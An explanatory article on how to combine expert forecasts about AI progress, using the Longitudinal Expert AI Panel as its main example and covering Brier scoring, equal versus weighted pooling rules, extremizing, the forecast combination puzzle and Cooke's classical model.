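# Weighted and equal weighting of expert forecasts about AI

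## What an expert panel on AI forecasts and how answers are scored

An expert panel on AI is a group of people, chosen for what they know, who forecast how fast AI will improve and what effects it will have. The members disagree, often widely. In 2025, for example, one panel forecast whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (these are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize). A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at around 30% or lower. Anyone who wants a single number from such a panel needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines the forecasts.

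An expert's weight is their share of influence on the combined forecast, and all the weights sum to one. Equal weighting gives every expert the same weight. An organiser can instead give more weight to experts with a good track record (measured accuracy on earlier questions), high exposure (they work with the most advanced AI systems or observe them directly), or written reasoning that graders judge to be sound. In a prediction market, nobody assigns weights, and traders gain influence by betting money on their opinions.

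### Kinds of answer

Most examples below come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Panel members answer questions in rounds, called "waves", and the type of answer varies by question.

The simplest kind of answer is a probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers Wave 8, the median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. Panelists also forecast when this agreement would come, assuming it does. The median expert's central year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A date forecast is therefore a set of probabilities that the event will have happened by different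 years.

Panelists forecast quantities in much the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on Wave 4, reports panelists' forecasts of how much the top AI companies would be worth per employee in 2026. The median expert saw a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. Panelists also forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert's central forecasts were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030.

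LEAP also collects ratings, which cannot be scored. In Wave 8, Forecasting Research Institute researchers found that 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. Nothing that happens by 2046 will show who was right, because LEAP sets no measure for "somewhat positive" and names no judge. An organiser can count such answers and compare groups, but cannot learn from them which experts deserve more weight.

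Some questions fall between a rating and a forecast. Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. LEAP's experts gave probabilities for the level AI might reach by 2040, averaging 35% for Level 8, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10. To score these probabilities, someone will have to judge in 2040 which level AI has reached.

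One way round the problem is to ask experts to forecast a future vote. In its first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would pick each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match to reality. The votes can be counted, so the forecasts can be checked. But the answers are easy to misread, and the institute itself first reported the average expert's figure for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the mistake. Suppose an expert is certain that 23 in every 100 panelists will vote "rapid" and the other 77 will vote "slow". Her answer for the rapid scenario is 23%, but she thinks it has no chance of winning the vote. The institute changed its wording in November 2025 and now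 describes the 23% as the forecast share of panelists who will choose the rapid scenario.

The AGI question also depends on a vote, so its wording matters. The main definition requires a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote on the same page instead describes the target as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Two panelists using different definitions could agree on every fact about AI and still vote differently.

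### Resolved questions

A forecast can be scored only once its question is resolved, meaning that somebody has determined the outcome under criteria stated in advance. This takes work, and the recorded outcome can later be revised. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, the median forecast for the top score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer-use tasks, was 60%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* first gave the actual result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

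A question can also be partly settled while it is still open. After Wave 4 closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's set of LiveCodeBench Pro problems. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that the question can therefore no longer resolve below 33%. According to a reader's comment under the post, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem was therefore worth almost seven percentage points, which is too coarse a measure to judge a forecast of 14% precisely.

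Questions with near deadlines resolve first, so an organiser who measures a panel's accuracy this year mostly measures skill at short-range questions, and then has to assume that the same people are good at long-range ones. ForecastBench is the institute's running test in which AI systems and people forecast the same events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that only a fraction of its questions have resolved, and that those lean towards the shortest time horizons. Good Judgment sells forecasts by top human forecasters, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the problem applies to any panel. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on Wave 9, covers the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. If no such catastrophe occurs, forecasters get no score for that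 answer until the deadline passes.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability happen. The Brier score, which measures something different, is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

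Suppose four of ten questions turn out "yes". Ana answers 40% every time, so her calibration is perfect, since 40% of the events happened. Her penalty is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 for each "yes" and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 for each "no", which makes her average Brier score (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24. Ben answers 90% on the four events that happen and 10% on the six that don't. His penalty is 0.01 on every question, so his average is 0.01. Ben is a little worse calibrated than Ana, because his "90%" events happened every time, but he is far more useful because he could tell which events were likely to happen. Ana did barely better than someone who answers 50% to everything and always scores 0.25.

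The Brier score also gives panel members a reason to answer honestly, because honest answers score best on average. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 90% or 50% instead, she expects a worse score of 0.25.

Forecasts of dates and ranges can be scored the same way, because each point in them gives the probability of a yes-or-no event. For example, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the top AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026. If they turn out to be worth $15 million per employee, that forecast scores (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625. An organiser can score several such thresholds and average the scores.

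Researchers need many resolved questions to check calibration. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched the rates at which events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A single expert on an AI panel provides far less data. An expert with thirty resolved questions might have answered "70%" only four times, which is too few to tell whether such events happen 70% or 50% of the time.

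### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

At launch LEAP had 339 experts in four categories: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Fifty-four of the economists and 41 of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes LEAP as a monthly survey and plans to run it for three years. Wave 8 closed in May 2026, eleven months after the launch, so the waves have come slightly less often than monthly.

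About 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters answer alongside the experts for comparison. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, which in LEAP's case were about geopolitics. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* recounts a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. This is the same ability that separated Ben from Ana. Only resolved AI questions can show whether it carries over from geopolitics to AI.

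In LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed. On questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more or less AI progress, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% and more in 4%. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of cases.

LEAP differs from earlier surveys mainly in questioning the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It also notes that the median date for AGI in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047 in a 2023 survey, and that nobody knows how much of the shift was a response to evidence. A fixed panel at least lets organisers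 track changes in individuals' forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute researchers matched 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8, and compared the level that each expected AI to reach on the Technological Richter Scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. However, the 264 are only about two thirds of the experts and superforecasters on the launch roster, so even a fixed panel does not have the same respondents in every wave.

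For most questions the institute reports each group's median, although its Richter Scale figures are averages. A few extreme answers have little effect on a median, but it doesn't show how much the panelists disagree. The median expert in Wave 4 expected AI systems to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. Readers also tend to see the median without the reasoning behind it. In Wave 5 the median superforecaster predicted that AI systems would beat the superforecasters' own ForecastBench mark by 2028, and the institute put this in its summary. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the full report gives a very different picture.

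### Three ways to combine the answers, and who gets invited

Suppose that one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 40%. With equal weights the average is 25%. If the organiser assigns the second expert three quarters of the weight, the result is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 40% = 32.5%. In a prediction market the two would trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if the event happens, and observers would read a price of 30 cents as a probability of about 30%. The price would depend on how much each was willing to stake. (An average is only one possible pooling rule, and the choice between it and the median or an average of odds can change the answer as well.)

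Even with equal weighting, the organiser determines how much weight each group gets by choosing whom to invite. Staff of the five leading companies were 20 of LEAP's 339 experts, so they would hold about 6% of the weight in a simple average across all experts. Policy specialists would hold 35%. If the institute added another 100 people from those five companies, their share would rise to 27% without any change to the pooling rule. A median would also shift if the newcomers leaned one way.

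The institute reweights LEAP's public sample to match the US population, but it describes no such adjustment for the experts. It is hard to see what the target would be for them, because no census or agreed list shows, for example, what share of AI experts are economists.

The mix of professions seems to have made little difference so far. The institute compared its four categories of expert in pairs across the first three waves and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. But the test grouped all 76 industry members together, so it cannot show whether the 20 at the leading companies forecast differently from everyone else.

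## Equal weighting: the mean, the median and the average of odds

Suppose five experts put the chance of an event at 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%. If all five count equally, the combined forecast is 20%, 26% or 33%, depending on which of three common pooling rules the organiser uses.

### Three formulas for one panel

The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts, here (5 + 10 + 20 + 50 + 80) / 5 = 33%. Statisticians also call it the linear pool. The median is 20%. (With an even number of experts, it is the midpoint between the two middle answers.)

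The third rule averages odds instead of probabilities, using the geometric mean. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25, or one to four. The organiser multiplies the n experts' odds together and takes the nth root. The five experts' odds are 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 1 and 4. Their product is 0.00585, and its fifth root is 0.358, which corresponds to a probability of 0.358 / 1.358 = 26%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same answer, so people also call this rule the average of log odds.

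One argument for the mean comes from the Brier score. If the event happens, the five experts' scores average 0.529, while the mean forecast scores (0.33 − 1)² = 0.449. If it doesn't happen, the experts average 0.189 and the mean scores 0.109. The gap is 0.080 both times, which is the variance of the five forecasts. For any panel, the mean's Brier score equals the experts' average score minus the variance of their forecasts, so using the mean does at least as well as picking an expert at random would on average. The mean can still do much worse than the best expert, since the person who answered 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens.

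People who prefer the median usually worry about extreme or careless answers. If the most confident expert says 99% instead of 80%, the median stays at 20%, while the mean rises from 33% to 37% and the geometric mean of odds from 26% to 40%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers gives an example of this stability. Critics suspected that researchers who were unworried about AI had quit the 2023 survey partway, which would have inflated its median answers on AI risk. About 5% of those who started did not finish. Even if they were the 5% least worried, the true median would be at about the 47.5th percentile of the answers received, and the answer there was the same. But a median can also miss new information. If the experts at 50% and 80% both learned something that moved them to 95%, the median of the five would still be 20%.

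The main theoretical argument for averaging log odds is that the result is the same whether the experts update on new evidence before pooling or the organiser updates the pooled forecast afterwards, as Wallis (2011) explains in *Combining Forecasts*. Suppose a news report leads all five experts to double their odds of the event. The geometric mean of their new odds corresponds to 42%, and doubling the odds of the old 26% forecast also gives 42%. The mean fails this test, because the updated forecasts average 43%, while doubling the odds of the old 33% forecast gives 50%. The median passes if the number of experts is odd. However, averaging log odds makes the result very sensitive to extreme answers, and a single answer of 0% forces the pooled forecast to 0% whatever the others think.

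In *Aggregating predictions from experts*, McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on combining expert forecasts and found no accepted theory of how to do it, so researchers compare combination rules by their accuracy.

### Extremizing

All three rules give a forecast between the lowest and the highest answer, and sometimes the right answer lies outside that range. Suppose five experts would all give an event a 50% chance before seeing any evidence. Each then sees the result of a different, independent test, and each result multiplies the odds by 1.5. Every expert now says 60%, so the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 60%. But someone who had seen all five results would have odds of 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, or a probability of 88%.

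Extremizing means moving a combined probability away from 50% to correct for this. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, and in this example a power of 5 gives the right answer, 88%. But if all five experts had seen the same test result, 60% would already be right, and extremizing to 88% would be badly overconfident. The five answers are identical in both cases, so the organiser has to find out where the experts got their evidence. Members of an AI panel presumably read many of the same papers and benchmark results, which is a reason to extremize cautiously. The choice of power makes a big difference. On the panel whose odds average to 26%, a power of 1.5 gives 18% and a power of 2 gives 11%.

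Wallis calculates how much accuracy an average loses when experts share part of their evidence. He builds on a 1989 analysis by the economist Clive Granger and considers forecasts of quantities, such as economic growth, rather than probabilities. Suppose each of five experts averages a public estimate that they all share and a private estimate of their own. The errors in the six estimates are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Each expert's forecast then has an error variance of 0.5, and the mean of the five forecasts has a variance of 0.30. Averaging the six estimates directly would give a variance of 1/6, or about 0.17. The mean of the forecasts does worse because it gives the public estimate half of the total weight, when the best weight is a sixth. Adding more experts barely helps, because the variance stays above 0.25 however many there are.

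If the organiser knows the public estimate, she can remove the excess. In this example the best forecast is 5/3 of the experts' mean minus 2/3 of the public estimate. Usually, though, she can't tell the two kinds of evidence apart. Kim, Lim and Shaw raised this problem about financial analysts, in work that Wallis discusses. Wallis also describes a method by Christopher Crowe, who used revisions to the published average forecast of economic growth to estimate that average's error. Crowe fitted his model to data for 38 countries from 1989 to 2006 and found that the correction could have cut the typical error of the 2007 and 2008 forecasts by about 5%.

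Granger's correction moves a forecast away from the public estimate, while extremizing moves it away from 50%. The two directions can be opposite. Suppose the public evidence alone puts an event at 5%, and two experts with independent private evidence each say 20%. Each expert's private evidence has multiplied the odds by 4.75, so together they raise the chance to 54%. Extremizing the pooled forecast of 20% by squaring its odds lowers it to 6%.

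A similar problem arises when experts forecast a whole range of outcomes. McAndrew and colleagues describe a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that the mean of well-calibrated distributions is too spread out. Statisticians have proposed several remedies, most of which adjust the pooled distribution after averaging.

### The forecast combination puzzle

The simple average came before the weighted one, according to Granger (2001). An average of two forecasts had turned out to be more accurate than either, so he and John Bates asked whether a weighted average, which can favor the better forecast, would do better still. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) used the past errors of two sets of airline passenger forecasts to set their weights. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either original.

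Later researchers kept finding that a plain average of forecasts did as well as, or better than, an average with carefully estimated weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two forecasters' errors, and ρ the correlation between the errors. Assume that neither forecaster is too high or too low on average. If the first gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the error of the combination has variance

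V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

To find the lowest point, set the derivative with respect to w to zero:

2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσ₁σ₂ = 0.

Solving for w gives the best weight on the first forecaster:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 1.2 and the correlation is 0.7. Then ρσ₁σ₂ = 0.84, so w* = (1.44 − 0.84) / (1 + 1.44 − 1.68) = 0.60 / 0.76 = 0.79. The better forecaster should get almost four times as much weight as the other. Yet the error variance is 1.03 with equal weights and 0.97 with the best weights, a fall of only 6%. (The better forecaster alone has a variance of 1.00, slightly below the equal average, but the organiser can only use this if she knows who the better forecaster is.)

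In practice the organiser has to estimate w* from past errors. If her estimate is off, the variance rises by 0.76 times the square of the difference, so an estimate of 0.50 or 1.08 instead of 0.79 removes the whole gain over equal weights. According to *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025), estimating weights for m forecasters from T past outcomes adds, on average, about (m − 1) / T times the lowest achievable variance, even in the best case for estimation. With two forecasters and ten past outcomes, this adds 0.10 and brings the variance to 1.06, compared with 1.03 for equal weights. The two methods tie at about 15 outcomes, and with 30 the organiser keeps about half of the possible gain.

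Larger panels need far more data. LEAP began with 339 experts, so an organiser who wanted the best weights would have to estimate 338 of them. If the best weights could reduce the error variance by the same proportion as in the two-forecaster example, she would need about 5,100 past outcomes, each forecast by every expert, for her estimated weights to do as well as equal weights.

*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) traces the puzzle to this kind of estimation error and supports the common advice to ignore the correlation and to weight forecasters only by their past accuracy. In the example, the better forecaster then gets a weight of 1.44 / (1 + 1.44) = 0.59. The variance is just under 1.00, so the simpler rule still achieves about half of the gain.

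The correlation is also the hardest input to estimate. If it were 0.8 instead of 0.7, the best weight on the better forecaster would rise from 0.79 to 0.92. Above 0.83, the other forecaster's weight would become negative. Clemen and Winkler (1986) warned that such estimates can be quite unstable without a lot of data, especially when forecasts are highly correlated, as economic forecasts often are.

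Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, used a simulation to measure how estimating weights affects forecast error. They generated artificial data series and made two forecasts of each series' next value, one from the latest value and one from the value before it. They then estimated the best weights from 30 past observations, and repeated this a million times for each setting. When the two forecasts were equally good, the estimated weights produced an error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights did, which is close to the 1/30 that Elliott and Liao's formula predicts. When one forecast was much better, estimated weights did better than equal weights, in one case reducing the error variance from 2.71 to 2.28. The two methods tied in a case where the estimated weights averaged 0.27 and 0.73, so the best weights had to be quite far from equal before estimating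 them improved the combined forecast.

Claeskens and colleagues also show that estimated weights can bias the combined forecast even if every forecaster is unbiased. This happens when the weights and the forecasts depend on the same data, so that their errors are correlated. In their simulation the bias was negligible.

Results from real forecasters are similar. Elliott and Liao used a survey that has collected professional forecasts of US economic growth every quarter since 1968. They formed 6,648 groups of three people who had forecast more than 40 of the same quarters. Estimated weights always beat the simple average on the data used to estimate them, but on new data the simple average was more accurate in about half of the groups. The forecasters were about equally accurate, and the errors of every pair were positively correlated, usually strongly, so even the best weights could improve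 little on the simple average. The improvement is larger when some forecasters are much better than others. But when forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are positively correlated, Elliott and Liao find that even in the worst case for simple averaging, the best weights amount to dropping some forecasters and averaging the rest equally.

Timmermann, Genre and colleagues compared many weighting methods on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few of the methods beat the simple average at predicting economic growth or unemployment. The evidence for weighting was stronger for inflation, though the researchers qualified it.

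When the simple average is called "hard to beat", it has often only tied with weighted averages. Smith and Wallis re-examined a well-known example by the economists Stock and Watson and concluded that the simple average's advantage there was too small to matter in practice. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers one explanation for why ties are so common. A statistical test can detect which of two combinations of the same forecasts is more accurate only if their weights are surprisingly different, because noise in the forecasts swamps the difference in accuracy. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2019) suggest further causes, including faulty weighting formulas. Researchers may also have already screened out the weak forecasts, leaving less for the weights to correct.

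Some researchers are still looking for better ways to find weights. *The Simulacrum* (2026), for example, trains a neural network on artificial data for which the true weights are known. An organiser of an expert panel does not know the true weights. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) defends a simpler starting point, which is that equal performance is "arguably a plausible default" when it is unclear who is better.

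Most of this evidence concerns economic statistics, which come out every month or quarter and professionals forecast with similar skill. It doesn't show that AI experts are equally good at forecasting. If a few members of an AI panel are much better than the rest, giving them more weight could improve the combined forecast, but the organiser would need enough resolved questions to identify them.

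### Copied evidence and split panels

Equal weighting treats each person as a separate source of evidence, which is wrong if several of them rely on the same source. Suppose three more people join the five-expert panel after reading the report behind the 80% forecast, and all three repeat its figure. The mean rises from 33% to 51% and the geometric mean of odds from 26% to 47%. The median resists extreme answers but not copied ones, and it moves furthest, from 20% to 65%. The panel has no new evidence about the event, but one report now counts four times. If the organiser knew that the four shared a source, she could treat them as one expert.

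Experts who don't copy anyone can still make the same mistakes. If n experts each have an error variance of 1 and every pair's errors have correlation ρ, their average has a variance of ρ + (1 − ρ) / n. With a correlation of 0.7, averaging five experts reduces the variance to 0.76, and averaging 339 reduces it only to 0.70. Two experts with independent errors would do better than either group, with a variance of 0.50.

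A different problem arises when a panel splits into camps. Suppose three experts say 10% and two say 80%. The mean is 38%, which none of them believes. It may still be a sensible number to bet on for someone who can't tell which camp is right, but a reader who sees only the 38% will assume the experts were all mildly doubtful. The median is 10%, but it would jump to 80% if one of the three experts who said 10% switched to 80%.

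Forecasts of dates show the problem more clearly. Suppose one expert expects a milestone around 2030 and another around 2060, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of three years. The mean of the two distributions has two humps, with half of the probability around each expert's date. Its average is 2045 and its standard deviation is about 15 years, which at least shows that the date is very uncertain. The logarithmic pool, which corresponds to averaging log odds, takes the geometric mean of the two distributions and rescales it. The result is a single hump centred on 2045, with a standard deviation of three years. Wallis points out that a single hump can be convenient, but here it implies confidence in a date that both experts consider almost impossible.

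### How AI Impacts combines its respondents

The largest surveys of AI researchers use the mean of distributions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half saw fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave the probability that the milestone would happen by each date.

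Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs, giving a curve that starts at 0% today and rises towards 100% at a speed that depends on the person's answers. They then averaged everyone's curves with equal weights, so the combined probability for any year is the mean of the individual probabilities for that year. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. For "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, that year was 2047.

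The headline date is therefore neither the mean nor the median of the respondents' own dates. Suppose three people see a 50% chance of a milestone within 10, 20 and 100 years, and each person's forecast follows the simplest gamma curve, in which the milestone has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. Their average curve reaches 50% after about 23 years, while the median of their dates is 20 years and the mean is 43. The early part of an average curve is also easy to misread. The survey's pooled forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, which could mean that every respondent gave it 10%, or that a tenth of them were certain and the rest saw no chance.

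The fitting adds its own assumptions. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so the method cannot represent a respondent who thinks a milestone may never happen. Three points also provide little information about the shape of the curve far beyond the last point.

The wording of the questions mattered more than most choices of pooling rule would. Respondents who saw fixed probabilities gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and those who saw fixed dates gave it the same chance within 34. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups, so the 2047 forecast depends partly on their decision to give each wording to half of the sample. They also asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds like much the same milestone. That pooled forecast reached 50% in 2116, almost 70 years later, an inconsistency that averaging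 more people's forecasts would not resolve.

AI Impacts acknowledges that its respondents disagree so widely that each must be fairly inaccurate on average, though this doesn't show whether the pooled forecast is accurate. Surveying more people doesn't show that either. The 2023 forecast has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 forecast, which drew on 738 researchers. Grace and colleagues explain that the interval narrowed because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what the average researcher thinks, not because the researchers' predictions had converged.

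## Weights earned by measured accuracy

An organiser would need thousands of past outcomes to find the best possible weights for a panel as large as LEAP's. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that works with about ten. It scores each expert separately on questions with known answers and ignores correlations between experts' errors. Cooke calls it the classical model because it uses a test from classical statistics. The European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency have commissioned studies that use it, and the World Health Organization applied it to 72 experts on foodborne diseases.

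### How the classical model sets weights

The experts answer two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the organiser cares about. Seed questions come from the same field, and the organiser knows their answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers, called her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. They divide the possible values into four bins. If her probabilities are right, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values will fall into these bins, from lowest to highest, in the long run.

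The calibration score measures how far her results are from these percentages. Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of the N true answers that fell in each bin. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, use the statistic

D = 2N [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)],

where an empty bin adds nothing. D is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her calibration score is the chance that such a variable would be at least as large as her D, which statisticians call a p-value. A score near 0 means that a well-calibrated expert would almost never get results this bad.

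Suppose there are ten seed questions, and the true answers fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 times in an expert's four bins. Then D = 20 × (0.2 ln 4 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.2 ln 4) = 6.22, and her calibration score is about 0.10. Her 90% ranges missed four answers, when they should have missed about one. A second expert, with counts of 1, 4, 5 and 0, missed only one answer, which gives a D of 1.50 and a score of about 0.68. The score drops quickly as misses add up, so a third expert, who missed six answers with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, gets only 0.002. Overly wide ranges also lower the score. An expert whose ranges catch all ten answers, five on each side of his medians, scores 0.55, less than the second expert's 0.68.

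A well-calibrated expert can still be vague, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the organiser finds an interval that holds every expert's numbers and the true answer, and adds a margin (usually 10%) at each end. She then compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over the whole interval. If the four bins cover shares r₁ to r₄ of the interval, the score is

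0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄),

averaged over the questions. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16, and one who answers 10, 30 and 50 scores 0.58. It makes no difference to this score whether either of them is right.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. If the expert with a calibration score of 0.68 has an information score of 0.58, his product is 0.39. If the expert with a calibration score of 0.10 has an information score of 1.16, her product is 0.12. In a panel of these two, he would get 77% of the weight, even though her ranges are half as wide. Calibration typically affects the weights more than information does, because calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands and information scores usually differ much less.

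Finally, experts whose calibration scores fall below a cutoff get no weight. To choose the cutoff, the organiser tries different values, pools the experts' seed answers using the weights each value produces, and scores each pooled forecast as if it were another expert. She keeps the cutoff that gives the best score. Cooke and Goossens explain that the cutoff also gives experts a reason to be honest, since in the long run they can maximise their expected weight only by stating what they really believe.

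The cutoff can leave only one or two experts with any weight. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, two of the eight experts received all the weight, 0.77 and 0.23. The effective number of experts, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, fell from 8 to about 1.6. In a study of Dutch office rents, one portfolio manager out of five experts received all the weight. Pooling his forecasts with those of one other expert would have scored better, but any cutoff that admitted that expert would also have admitted a third, who was better calibrated. The equally weighted forecast's medians were slightly closer to the actual rents, but the classical model's scores don't measure that distance.

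That omission is deliberate, because counting bins avoids having to add errors measured in different units. An AI panel forecasts percentages, dollars and years, and there is no obvious way to add an error of five percentage points to an error of two million dollars.

Cooke also rejects the Brier score as a basis for weights. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013), he imagines two forecasters who give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, each using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when she says less than 50% and always rains when she says more. The first has an average Brier score of 0.17 and the second has 0.08, which is better because lower scores are better, although Cooke considers her "massively inaccurate". But anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should prefer the second forecaster,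 for the same reason that Ben was more useful than Ana. The Brier score seems the better basis for weights on yes-or-no questions about AI. The classical model suits questions where the organiser needs a trustworthy range.

### Tests on questions the weights had not seen

Cooke and Goossens collected 45 panels, with 521 experts in total, on subjects including nuclear accidents, volcanoes and option trading. In 27 of the panels, the weighted forecast scored better than both the equally weighted forecast and the best single expert. In another 15, the best expert received all the weight, so the weighted forecast was the same as that expert's. The equally weighted forecast scored best in one of the remaining panels, and the best expert scored best in the other two.

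This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the seed questions that produced these scores also set the weights and the cutoff. A fair test needs other questions. The target questions would be ideal, but they are usually about things that nobody can measure soon. Researchers have instead set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest.

In 2008, Robert Clemen became the first to test accuracy-based weights by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest and using them to forecast the answer to the removed question. Accuracy-based weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, accuracy-based weights would do at least that well about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach and found a significant advantage for accuracy-based weights across 28 studies, but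 no significant difference when they extended the test to 40. Colson and Cooke (2017) review these tests in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* and note that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those in the original database.

Cooke's main objection is that testing forecasts by removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and half of the tosses land heads. The two deserve equal weight, so their pooled forecast is 50%. If one toss that landed tails is removed, the first expert's record improves, because he had given tails only a 20% chance. A simple rule that weights experts by the probability they gave to the remaining results then gives him 80% of the weight. The pooled chance of tails falls to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%, and that forecast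 is scored on the removed toss, which landed tails. The same thing happens in reverse when the removed toss landed heads. Over ten tosses, the weighted forecast's likelihood falls to about 1% of what it would be with equal weights.

The bias is real, but the objection also reveals a weakness in the weights, which can depend heavily on a single seed question. The study of radioactive material had 23 seed questions, and the leading expert's weight varied from 0.41 to 1 depending on which one Cooke left out.

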